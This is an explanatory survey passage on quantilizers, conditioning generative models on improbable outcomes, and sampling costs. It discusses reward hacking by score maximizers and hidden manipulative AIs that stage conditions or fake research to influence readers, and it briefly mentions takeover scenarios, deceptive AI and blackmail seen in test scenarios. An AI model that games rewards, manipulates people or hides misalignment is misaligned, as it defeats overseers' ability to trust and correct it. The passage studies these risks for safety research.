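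*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar but more general result. A capable enough maximizer of an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless people have specified the goal in astronomical detail. If the maximizer's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect goal still gives better results than the status quo. The theorem supports the idea that a safe and useful setting exists, but someone still has to find it.

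### Harms that escape the bound

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines the condition that harm is never negative. He splits an action's true value into the explicit score and a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k on average on the hidden part. If the hidden part can only be a loss, a quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. If the hidden part can also be a gain of up to c, this lower bound falls by a further (1/q − 1) × c. The possible shortfall is unlimited if hidden gains are unlimited.

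For example, suppose that half of the base model's outputs do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful outputs all score slightly higher, a 1-bit quantilizer picks only from that half, and the average falls to −100. Taylor's bound still holds, because average harm, counted separately from good, has only doubled from 50 to 100. The rest of the fall comes from losing the good outputs that had balanced the harm, and the theorem doesn't limit that loss.

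Carey shows that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, exact imitation of the demonstrations is the only strategy with any guarantee. When losses are limited but gains are not, either imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee. So the case for quantilizing is strongest in tasks where ordinary work does little good beyond what the score measures.

Repeated decisions cause a different problem, which MIRI's announcement lists among the design's limits. The bits add up, so a 1-bit quantilizer that makes 20 separate decisions can make a particular sequence of choices 2²⁰, or about a million, times likelier. An early discussion of quantilizers imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer happens to record the trades as 0s and 1s and then runs the record as software. Each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be with coin flips,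 but a long enough series could spell out a dangerous program. If the harm from separate decisions simply adds up, the total is still at most 1/q times the original. Covering harms that arise from combinations of decisions requires quantilizing the whole sequence as a single choice, which leaves much less selection for each decision.

Sources also disagree about whether a quantilizer would delegate its job to a maximizer. An agent that only seeks a good enough result might build a maximizer because it would surely deliver one. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base model makes it very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right. The cap keeps building a maximizer rare if it is already rare under the base model, but it gives little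 protection if the people the base model imitates often hand their work to optimizing software.

### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey also ran some of the first experiments, on three simulated tasks where the score captures only part of what the designer wants:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. Carey's data were 901 recordings of human play.
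- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and travel forward, but the score measures how far it leans forward. There were about 3,800 recordings, made by Carey and a student volunteer in around four hours.
- In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The data were 380 recordings from a public collection.

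For each task, Carey trained small neural networks to imitate the best-scoring 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of the recordings, a range of 1 to 6.6 bits. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

The maximizers got high scores but did badly at the real task. In Mountain Car, the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, it leaned forward until it fell over, and in Video Pinball, it trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they didn't consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating everyone, but imitating larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

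Video Pinball was the only task where the theorem applied, because the bumper trick can only make the true result worse than the score. But the theorem assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, and Carey's networks only approximated this from a limited set of recordings. The top 1% of 380 games is fewer than four games, and a network may learn to play badly from so few. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from staying close to human play, and the extra selection clearly helped in one of the three tasks.

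### Norms that nobody wrote down

Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) explains why staying close to human play might help so much. Marks starts with images. If we adjust a picture until an image classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, we get a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces a normal cat instead, because it generates pictures like those it was trained on.

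An agent can work the same way. A *decision transformer* is a network that learns to predict sequences of game states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts text. After training on recordings of people doing a task, it can be conditioned on a high final score. It then takes the actions it predicts a person who gets that score would take.

Suppose the people in the recordings never knock over vases because they know nobody wants them broken. The model is then unlikely to knock one over, even if the score ignores vases. Marks likewise expects the model to be unlikely to reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. The model also learns from existing recordings, so it doesn't have to break vases during training to find out what happens.

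Conditioning on a score works best if people have attained that score before. Marks prefers to ask for something like the 95th percentile of past scores, and points out that this is a quantilizer. It uses 4.3 bits, so it can make broken vases at most 20 times as common. He is more nervous about weighting outputs by the exponential of their reward, since a high enough reward can make even a very unusual action probable.

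The vase argument thus applies Taylor's bound with a base rate close to zero, and its reliability depends on how well we know that rate. If people broke a vase once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 recordings would still have about a 5% chance of showing no broken vases. At the 95th percentile, the upper bound on the probability of a broken vase would then be 1 in 50. The relevant base rate is also the trained model's, which may be higher than the humans'.

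A commenter argued that because people avoid vases, the recordings contain little about what to do next to one, so a model that strays too close by accident may behave erratically. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain a problem. He offered weak evidence that the model would stay predictable: DALL-E 2, an image generator, still drew normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and GPT-3 tried to continue nonsense text normally. This support seems thin, since a picture can look normal without being the right response to the prompt.

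Another commenter raised the repetition problem, in which a series of individually human-like actions can add up to a plan no human would follow. Conditioning on the final score of a whole attempt avoids this in principle, because the cap then applies to the attempt rather than to each step. In practice, whether this works depends on how accurately the model predicts long sequences. Marks adds that bad behaviour may be statistically similar to good behaviour, in which case a small departure from human play could produce it.

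The method is also limited to tasks that people can demonstrate safely, and to roughly the best human performance. Marks proposes going further by continuing to train the model on its own attempts, which changes the base model.

### Whether a few bits are worth having

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) accepts that a conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but argues that making it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One sample from a model of good people is about as safe and as capable as a person. Sampling many times and keeping the best might return the work of a better biologist than any now alive, a biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Taylor had proposed a variant that limits impact only in a chosen area, but Jermyn couldn't see how it avoided this trade-off.

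He also objects to the amount of compute required. A quantilizer needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of samples. He suspects that training a bigger model for longer would be a better use of the compute.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems built without a generative model, when the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering. They aren't meant to be safer than the generative model they draw from. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the chance that the training data were unsafe, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the repeated sampling.

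Jermyn's numbers for the bell-curve example support using only a few bits. The first 5 bits take 32 draws and raise the average score by 2.25 standard deviations, while the next 5 multiply the number of draws by 32 and add only 1.1. Each additional 5 bits also multiplies the bound on harm by 32. But using few bits is only useful if the base model already produces nearly good enough work fairly often, and for the hardest tasks it won't.

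The proof doesn't need a ceiling on the hidden harm of each action, though another commenter said that the guarantee fails without one, and Jermyn doubted that useful ceilings exist. A single output may do any amount of harm, as long as the base model's *average* harm is small. That condition is still hard to meet when the worst outcomes are very bad, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of them can dominate the average.

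### Quantilizers and optimizers with limited output

A forum post from 2021 makes a more basic objection. It compares a 2⁻ⁿ-quantilizer with a perfect optimizer that can choose any strategy it can write down in n bits, and claims that the two do equally well at any goal, give or take a fixed number of extra bits. People at MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with that approach, so the post concludes that quantilizers are a failure too.

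To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, the post assumes that the base model favours strategies with short descriptions, so that a strategy that takes n bits to write has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. The strategy the optimizer picks, together with any better ones, then makes up at least the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the ranking. A quantilizer that uses n + c bits samples only from that top fraction, so it must pick something at least as good.

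For the other direction, suppose a pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of strategies that resemble fair draws from the base model. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 10, the first several thousand entries almost certainly include one, and about 13 bits are enough to write its number. The optimizer can output this number with a short instruction to generate the list and carry out that entry, so its best option is at least as good as that strategy.

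The assumption about short descriptions is doubtful for a base model of human behaviour. "Copy this file to every computer you can reach" is a short instruction that very few people ever carry out. If a strategy takes 10 bits to write down but has a base probability of one in a billion, the optimizer may choose it every time, while a 10-bit quantilizer chooses it at most about one time in a million. Thirty extra bits add little to the length of a long program, but they multiply a quantilizer's bound on harm by about a billion.

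The reverse argument needs a way to draw from the base model. If the base model is a large neural network, the optimizer can't describe it in a few bits, so someone has to supply it. The optimizer then picks the best of about 2ⁿ samples, which is *best-of-N* sampling with N = 2ⁿ. An output x can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N × P(x), so best-of-N has the same kind of cap as a quantilizer. When the two designs are equivalent, the limited optimizer inherits the quantilizer's guarantee. An optimizer that can send any n bits it likes into the world is not equivalent to a quantilizer and has no such guarantee.

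### The cost in performance

Building a rough quantilizer is easy today. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum introduction to the idea, suggests sampling from a trusted language model, scoring the samples with a reward model, and rejecting those below the chosen percentile. Best-of-N is simpler and nearly as good. Directly training a model to behave like a quantilizer is harder. In a comment thread at Forethought, a research organization, one of the people proposing risk-averse AI called this an open problem. The LessWrong forum's page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

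The main doubt about quantilizers is whether anyone would want to use one. Another commenter on the introduction thought that a quantilizer made from a language model would perform too poorly. Some newer work tries to keep strong selection and correct the scores instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the problem that a reward model may be accurate only on typical responses. It lowers the scores of unusual responses before best-of-N selects the highest-scoring one.

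In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe the intuition behind quantilizers as being that gaming the reward takes more optimization pressure than finding the desired behaviour. They also don't expect quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because a uniform limit on optimization restricts how well an agent can plan and act. This objection applies to agents that do all their work under the limit, and is weaker against choosing the best of 32 drafts. It isn't an experimental result, and Shah and colleagues say that most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems. The exception they name is training that rewards an agent only over a short horizon, with an overseer's approval standing in for later results.

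## The view that very unlikely conditions return something other than what was wanted

Taylor's bound limits how much harm a condition can do but doesn't describe what form the harm would take. Other AI safety researchers predict that a conditioned model will mostly return the most likely ways for the target event to happen, and that these may not be what the user wanted if the event is very unlikely.

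Suppose a visitor enters a room and finds ten coins on a table, all heads up. Ten fair tosses give this result 1 time in 1,024. But before looking, the visitor thought there was a 1% chance that somebody had arranged the coins by hand, and anyone who did so would have chosen all heads. For two rival explanations A and B of an event E, Bayes' rule is

odds of A to B given E = earlier odds of A to B × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

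The prior odds that the ten coins were arranged rather than tossed are 1 to 99. Seeing ten heads multiplies those odds by 1,024, to about 10 to 1, or a 91% probability that the coins were arranged. Someone who conditions a model on ten heads to read about a lucky streak will therefore mostly read about a person arranging coins.

An odd explanation becomes more probable than the ordinary one only if it makes the event much likelier, so rarity alone isn't enough. Any particular mixed sequence of ten coin flips also has 10 bits of improbability, as do many ordinary runs of weather, but nobody has a reason to arrange them.

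*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 forum post, points out that a model conditioned on somebody having a lot of paperclips will describe a trip to the store. This is reassuring as long as an ordinary cause is the most likely one. The post also adapts a time-travel scheme from a novel, in which somebody who wants a password sets things up so that, in theory, only a note from the future with the right password leads to a consistent history. The note could instead read "Do not mess with time", which is just as consistent and much simpler. The jammed Outcome Pump is a similar case.

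The most likely cause of an improbable outcome depends on the information the model has. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, while one in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI systems improve, a request for outstanding work becomes more likely to return an AI's work.

### Surviving for strange reasons

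One plan for using a predictive model is to have it predict the work of human researchers. The user might supply the title page of an article dated 2050 by someone who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and a good enough model would write the rest of the article decades early. According to an argument from an AI safety forum, this is the best of the simple proposals, but it can supply only a limited number of bits.

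Suppose the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. In the other 31 of 32 futures, an AI has taken over and writes anything that appears under the researcher's name, probably to influence whoever reads it. Restricting the model to futures where humanity survives takes 5 bits of optimization. Asking for writing from a nearer date is safer because it leaves less time for a takeover, so on this view it is better to start with a near date and read the results before asking for writing from later ones.

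The user could also add the condition that no AI takes over. At 5 bits, where the chance of avoiding a takeover is 1 in 32, this might work as hoped. At 20 bits the chance is about one in a million, and many bizarre events are about that likely. For example, a nuclear war or an asteroid could prevent a takeover by ending civilization, including AI research. Suppose such events have a combined probability of one in a million. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 1 in 32, they account for 0.003% of the futures without one. If the only other way to avoid a takeover is careful research, with a chance of one in ten million, they account for 91%, and few of those futures contain a useful article.

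On this argument, predicting researchers helps mainly when they were already close to succeeding. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same difficulty, that without some further remedy the method works only if things were already going to go well. One commenter on the forum argument thought a one-in-a-million estimate of survival far too pessimistic. Another replied that people's uncertainty matters less than the model's, since a model able to predict research decades ahead would probably also make a confident prediction about an AI takeover. That prediction could be favorable, and if the model gives survival a high probability, conditioning on it takes very few bits.

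Changing the model's internals might avoid the problem. Conditioning on ten heads makes it likely that somebody arranged the coins, but turning the coins to heads inside a simulation doesn't, because the change overrides whatever put them there. Researchers had some success in making small changes of this kind to language models, though the argument's author doubted that the technique could yet produce a world where AI never takes over. The change would also have to be detailed. If it specifies only "no takeover", the model still fills in the most likely way for that to happen, such as the asteroid.

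### An AI that stages the condition

A hidden AI could also bring about the condition itself. james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, consider a user who wants alignment research from a world where everyone has agreed to work on the problem. The user writes fake news articles and press statements about the agreement, adds the title of a paper reviewing the next ten years of research, and lets the model continue. The continuation depends on what would explain the articles, which might be a real agreement or an AI that had already taken over in secret and staged both the agreement and the research.

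In the post, the AI does this because it suspects that people somewhere are using a model to predict its world. If those people act on research it has written, it gains influence over their world while using few resources. This can work even if the predictive model does not share the AI's aims, as long as the model assigns some probability to such an AI having written the text.

Call a predicted world *natural* if it contains no manipulative AI. Let n be the probability that the model gives to a natural world before any condition, and let c be the probability of the condition in a natural world. The post assumes that a manipulative AI foresees the condition and always meets it. The condition then holds in a natural world with probability n × c and in a manipulated one with probability 1 − n, so

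P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

The condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/c, so they double with every bit. With n = 0.99, the arithmetic is the same as for the coins.

| Bits | Natural if n = 0.99 | Natural if n = 0.9999 | Natural if n = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.7% | 99.997% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 49% |

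The probability of manipulation reaches 50% at log₂(n / (1 − n)) bits, which is 6.6, 13.3 and 19.9 bits for the three columns. Making a hidden AI a hundred times less likely beforehand raises this threshold by only 6.6 bits. Whether a given number of bits is safe depends on n, which is a probability the model assigns and its users may have no reliable way to measure.

Simulating a plan can be better than carrying it out, even when the simulation is unlikely to be natural. If people carried out the plan in reality, it would succeed with probability c, so by the formula simulating is better whenever c is below 2 − 1/n. With n = 0.99, that covers every plan with less than about a 99% chance of working. For example, a 10-bit plan succeeds 0.1% of the time in reality, while a simulation of it is natural 9% of the time. If n is 0.5 or less, simulating is never better. This comparison assumes that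 a natural simulation always returns a usable solution. It also assumes that a failed plan is as bad as reading a manipulative AI's output, which the post treats as immediately fatal, although a failed plan might leave time to try another.

The post also gives a rule for the least probable condition ever worth using. The probability of the condition should never be less than

(prior odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds of success by some other strategy)

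Below that point, the odds that the simulation is natural are worse than the odds that the other strategy succeeds. With n = 0.99, the prior odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. The limit is then 6.6 bits if the other strategy has a 50% chance of success, 9.8 bits if it has a 10% chance, and 3.5 bits if it has a 90% chance. james.lucassen and evhub would stay well away from the limit, because using a condition near it requires extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. They recommend the broadest condition that is still sufficient, since every unnecessary detail adds bits.

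Adding details to a prompt can quickly make the outcome it describes improbable. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier post, Adam Jermyn drafted a prompt for a "Textbook from the Future" in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, restricts powerful chips, and spends 2% of world output on alignment. These arrangements last 2,000 years, after which researchers publish a textbook and others spend a century checking its proofs. A commenter feared that the most likely world to fit this description is one where a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and is faking this history in the hope that somebody will simulate it. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than people having done something odd. The formula can't settle this independently, because it assumes that the AI would produce exactly this history.

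### How well the AI can guess

Jermyn later challenged this assumption in a comment on the strategy post. If the AI has to guess the condition and gets it right with probability p, the formula becomes

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)p)

If 99% of worlds are natural (n = 0.99) and a manipulated world meets the condition with probability p = 1/100, a 10-bit condition returns a natural world 91% of the time, compared with 9% when manipulated worlds always meet it. If p is smaller than c, the probability that a natural world meets the condition, then meeting it is evidence against manipulation. Jermyn suggested choosing at random from ten equally good conditions, so that the AI couldn't guess the right one more than a tenth of the time.

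Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful events can't occur together, each has a natural probability of 1/8, and we condition on one of them at random. The AI guesses which one correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds of manipulation double. But conditioning on "one of these four events happens", which has a natural probability of 1/2, also doubles the odds. Randomizing is therefore no better than conditioning on the less specific outcome. Jermyn accepted this, although Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on the idea.

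The reply deals with randomizing, but an AI might fail to guess the condition for many other reasons. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concedes that a malign AI clearly can't always know and fake the exact condition, and that any failure to do so helps the user. The percentages in the table are best read as a worst case for a given n.

A formula that compares only a hidden AI with real researchers overstates the probability of each, because it leaves out more ordinary explanations such as jokes, fiction and prompts. The same paper notes that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a good April Fools' joke. A model may also treat a very unlikely text as somebody's prompt and continue it with more prompt. The paper proposes adding further observations, such as signed testimonials and news reports. These would rule out the harmless explanations but not a hidden AI,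 because an AI able to fake anything could also fake the testimonials.

### Proposed remedies

*Conditioning Predictive Models* goes through a series of remedies, and most of them work by raising either n or c.

One way to raise n is to predict the past, using a model trained only on data from before powerful AI was plausible. The relevant probability is then the one the model would have assigned to a hidden AI at that earlier time. However, the model can't learn from anything more recent. Training on everything and then conditioning on a different past avoids this problem, but the model has already learned what really happened. If conditioned on a nuclear war in 2020, it may treat the report as fiction, or as a sign that an AI has tampered with the record.

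Another approach is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. Some of this text would probably slip through, and a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted.

Users could also condition on events that slow AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. The paper considers a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, since the user needs only their writing. Such events make it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI during the predicted period, but they don't lower the probability the model assigns to one already existing. They also add bits of improbability to the condition. Once the condition is less probable than the AI's existence, the AI is, in the paper's view, the more likely source of the output.

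Users can raise c by asking for less. The paper suggests listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring how good the results are at each step, and stopping when they no longer improve. Asking for work beyond the model's ability makes an AI author more likely and gains nothing. Users might also ask how to condition the model safely before asking it to solve alignment, because people are more likely to make progress on the smaller problem.

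Dividing the work into separate requests seems to help most. With n = 0.99, one 10-bit request is natural 9% of the time, two unrelated 5-bit requests are both natural 57% of the time, and ten unrelated 1-bit requests are all natural 82% of the time. These figures assume that the risks are independent and that each part can start from the world as it is. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* similarly favours simulating the steps separately when a plan is unlikely to work.

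Research often has to build on earlier results, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns against feeding one prediction into the next. A year's research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year, so the bits add up again. A commenter on the limited-bits argument proposed a version in which the simulated researcher wakes up repeatedly on the same date, with written notes of all previous work but no memory of it. The simulation never goes far into the future, and the real researcher could occasionally check whether the predictions were still accurate. Whether this avoids the problem depends on how the notes are supplied. If they are part of an observation that the model has to explain, they look like research that came from nowhere. If the system models only how the researcher responds to notes, it doesn't have to explain where they came from.

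The remaining remedies accept that an AI may be the source. One is to allow only machine-checkable proofs, but according to the 2023 paper, people couldn't formally verify most of what they would want, and the checking procedure might itself have flaws. Another is to condition on developers having used a safer method to build their AIs. That requires knowing a safer method, so the paper presents it mainly as a backstop. None of the remedies removes the upper limit. The paper concludes that a request for something no human society could produce practically guarantees an AI author.

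### A textbook from 2100

Beren Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) that asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to solve alignment can't work even in theory. A language model learns which texts are likely in a dataset like the one it was trained on. A dataset collected in 2022 has no chance of containing a real textbook from 2100, but it may well contain people's guesses about one. An accurate model will therefore write such a guess, and making it more accurate will only make it better at reproducing those guesses.

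Millidge allows one exception. A model might reach a correct solution by misgeneralizing, if it were capable enough to work one out but not to recognize that such a text doesn't belong in its data. He expects this to become less likely as models improve.

The argument depends on what the model has learned to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training data cover many dates, and that developers often train a model further on newer text. A model might therefore treat its data as continuing into the future. Developers could encourage this by training on texts in date order, so that the model always has to predict what comes next, or by labelling each text with its date and source. Millidge's figure of zero is too strong for a model that learns this way, though it still seems to fairly describe a model that has learned to expect only text from the present.

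Commenters on Millidge's post doubted that modelling a distribution restricts a model much, since any task can be phrased that way. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human. If so, a model could become more capable than the people it learned from. But Millidge's point is about what the model will write, and even a very capable predictor of present-day authors would still write what they would.

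His argument and the manipulative-AI argument are therefore hard to apply to the same request. A model that treats "2100" as a label on present-day speculation won't return the work of an AI or a researcher from 2100. Users who make it more useful by having it predict the real future bring back the danger of predicting a future AI. Setting the request in the present doesn't remove the danger entirely, because a complete solution is very unlikely to appear today, and the model may attribute it to an AI that already exists.

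### Evidence from real models

The manipulation formula follows mathematically from its assumptions, which include a predictor that is as capable as it needs to be and updates correctly on any condition, however strange. Experiments cannot refute the mathematics, but they can show whether real models behave like that predictor.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* tried a few informal prompts on versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model began by saying that there is no single solution. When the prompt also attributed the text to ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The attribution made such a claim more likely without making it true. Another version wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI had written the article. The manipulation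 argument requires this kind of inference about authorship, but OpenAI had trained the model further after pretraining, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

The evidence on dates fit Millidge's view better. GPT-3.5 often judged a newspaper article inauthentic if it was dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. A model that overlooks such clues is far from able to infer a hidden AI from small oddities in a staged news story.

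More recent work bears on the proposal to predict the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events, especially when those events are only causally connected to the question. Training from scratch on old text works better. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how surprising, in bits, descriptions of historical events are to models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. The surprise begins to rise for events around the cutoff and settles at a higher level for later ones. These models lack the later knowledge, but they are small. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930, as one of the largest. The results also fit Millidge's claim that a model's probabilities follow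 its data, although greater surprise at later events doesn't show that a model can't forecast at all.

In late 2025 Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, returned to the subject in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks models trained only to predict have remained predictors as they have grown, and he now puts the chance of a catastrophe from that stage of training alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He is more worried about which character a model adopts when developers train it further. A weak model does poorly when it imitates a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters drawn from fiction about AI. A stronger model can act on its best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and it may guess that such an AI would be misaligned and hide its misalignment well. Hubinger believes the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail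 in test scenarios, comes mostly from models adopting the fictional characters.

None of these experiments measures n, or how it changes as a condition becomes less likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests experiments that would come closer. Researchers could tell a model that somebody has invented molecular nanotechnology and ask whether the inventor was a human or an AI. They could also compare its answers after telling it that chip production has fallen, that every AI has spontaneously melted, or that the current period is ancient Greece.

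## How much sampling an unlikely outcome costs

Jermyn objected to quantilizers partly because each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed. This happens when a sampler searches blindly. Many goals have some structure that lets a sampler avoid the doubling, though a few provably have no such structure. If no method could avoid it, conditioning a model on a very unlikely outcome would be impractical, and worries about 40-bit or 60-bit goals would be mostly theoretical.

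### Blind search

Rejection sampling takes 1/P(E) draws on average, so a 40-bit goal takes 2⁴⁰ draws, or about 1.1 trillion. If each draw cost a tenth of a cent, a 20-bit goal would cost about $1,000, a 30-bit goal about $1.1 million, and a 40-bit goal about $1.1 billion. If the price per draw halved, the same budget would cover one more bit.

These are averages, and the number of draws needed varies from one search to the next. The chance that N draws all miss is (1 − P(E))^N, which is close to e^(−N × P(E)) when P(E) is small. With N = 1/P(E), the chance of missing is about 37%, so the search succeeds about 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about three times as many draws. With far fewer than 1/P(E) draws, the chance of success is roughly N × P(E), so a billion draws have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a 40-bit goal.

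Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and keeps the best one, which steers slightly less than conditioning does. To see how much less, describe each draw by its percentile u in the base model's ranking, from 0 to 1. The best of N draws is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N, so its density is N u^(N−1). The base model's density is 1 everywhere. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(N u^(N−1)), and since ln u averages −1/N for the best draw,

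KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

Best-of-N sampling with N = 1,024 has a KL divergence of 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits, from the original model. Conditioning on the top 1/1,024 of outputs takes the same number of draws on average but gives a divergence of 10 bits. Best-of-1,024 diverges less because about 37% of the time none of its draws is in the top 1/1,024, and it returns a worse output.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even always returning the better output is only 1 bit from the base model, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. On the ten-switch lock, where the only scores are open and shut, 1,024 draws open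 the lock 63% of the time and move the model about 5.4 bits. The formula is nearly exact when no two outputs tie and each is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one. Long texts with finely graded scores fit these conditions reasonably well.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N can beat a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time. For N = 4 that is 80%, with a KL divergence of less than 1 bit from the original model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares best-of-N with the highest-reward model that stays within a fixed KL budget. It assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and that the reward is a sum over neighbouring parts of the text. As outputs get longer, the two become almost the same, measured per token, provided that N is the exponential of the budget. Each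 extra bit of budget therefore still doubles the number of draws. These results assume that the score is accurate, but learned reward models are often inaccurate.

### Whether cleverer sampling helps

Rejection sampling discards most of its draws, while *importance sampling* keeps them all and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the base model. Weighted averages over the draws then estimate averages under the target.

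Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that importance sampling takes about e^KL draws, where KL is the KL divergence, in nats, of the target from the distribution sampled. Substantially more draws are enough for accurate estimates, and with substantially fewer, some estimates are very likely to be badly wrong. For a model conditioned on an event E, KL is ln(1/P(E)), so importance sampling takes about 1/P(E) draws, the same as rejection sampling.

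Sanz-Alonso (2016) explains the lower limit in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*. The N draws start with equal weights. Reweighting can at most put all the weight on one draw, which gives a KL divergence of ln N nats from equal weights. A sample of 1,024 draws can therefore represent a change of at most 10 bits.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's result requires the logarithm of the weight to usually be close to its average. Conditioning satisfies this exactly because it multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same factor, but other changes to a model may not. In the earlier example, a change of 1 bit makes a one-in-a-million disaster 7% likely, yet two draws from the base model would almost certainly contain no disasters. The relevant measure in such cases is *coverage*, the largest ratio of an output's probability under the desired distribution to its probability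 under the base model, which here is 70,000. For a conditioned model, the largest ratio and the average one are both 1/P(E).

Importance sampling with the base model also can't learn along the way. A trainer could update the model after a few promising draws and sample from the new version, which might reach the goal sooner. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower bound that allows for this. Their algorithms try to learn the tilted distribution for a given KL penalty β. They may sample from the base model or from any updated version, where an update changes the model's log-probabilities by a weighted sum of d features. Let C be the coverage of the tilted distribution and R_max the largest possible reward. Informally, every algorithm needs at least about

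min(C, e^(R_max/β)) samples

The second term reflects how much the trainer is asking for. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000. This is small for a 40-bit goal because the tilted model would succeed only about once in 50 million attempts. For it to succeed half the time, β has to fall to about 0.036, and C is then about 550 billion.

The proof considers a case where a single high-reward output is hidden among many others. An updated model is no more likely than the base model to produce that output unless the update already points almost exactly towards it. An algorithm can either guess directions, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of features, or draw about C outputs from the base model. The theorem requires enough features that guessing would take too many tries, and it excludes algorithms that check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible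 outputs. Its bound applies to the number of samples, not reward checks. Even when coverage is poor, an algorithm can keep the number of checks small by choosing carefully which outputs to check, but it still has to generate the samples.

This worst-case bound shows that every training method needs exponentially many samples for at least one goal. It doesn't show whether ordinary goals resemble a single output hidden among many.

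### Easy to check and hard to find

A system might avoid sampling by computing the conditioned model directly, but no fast method can do this for every event unless some of the best-tested assumptions in computer science are wrong.

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits. It is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A base model that writes a random 256-bit key followed by the key's hash is quick to sample from. But conditioning the model on a particular hash value returns a key with that hash, so a fast and exact conditioning method would break the hash function. Bitcoin mining depends on a milder version of the same problem. Miners look for inputs whose hash is below a threshold, and they know of no fundamentally better method than trying one input after another.

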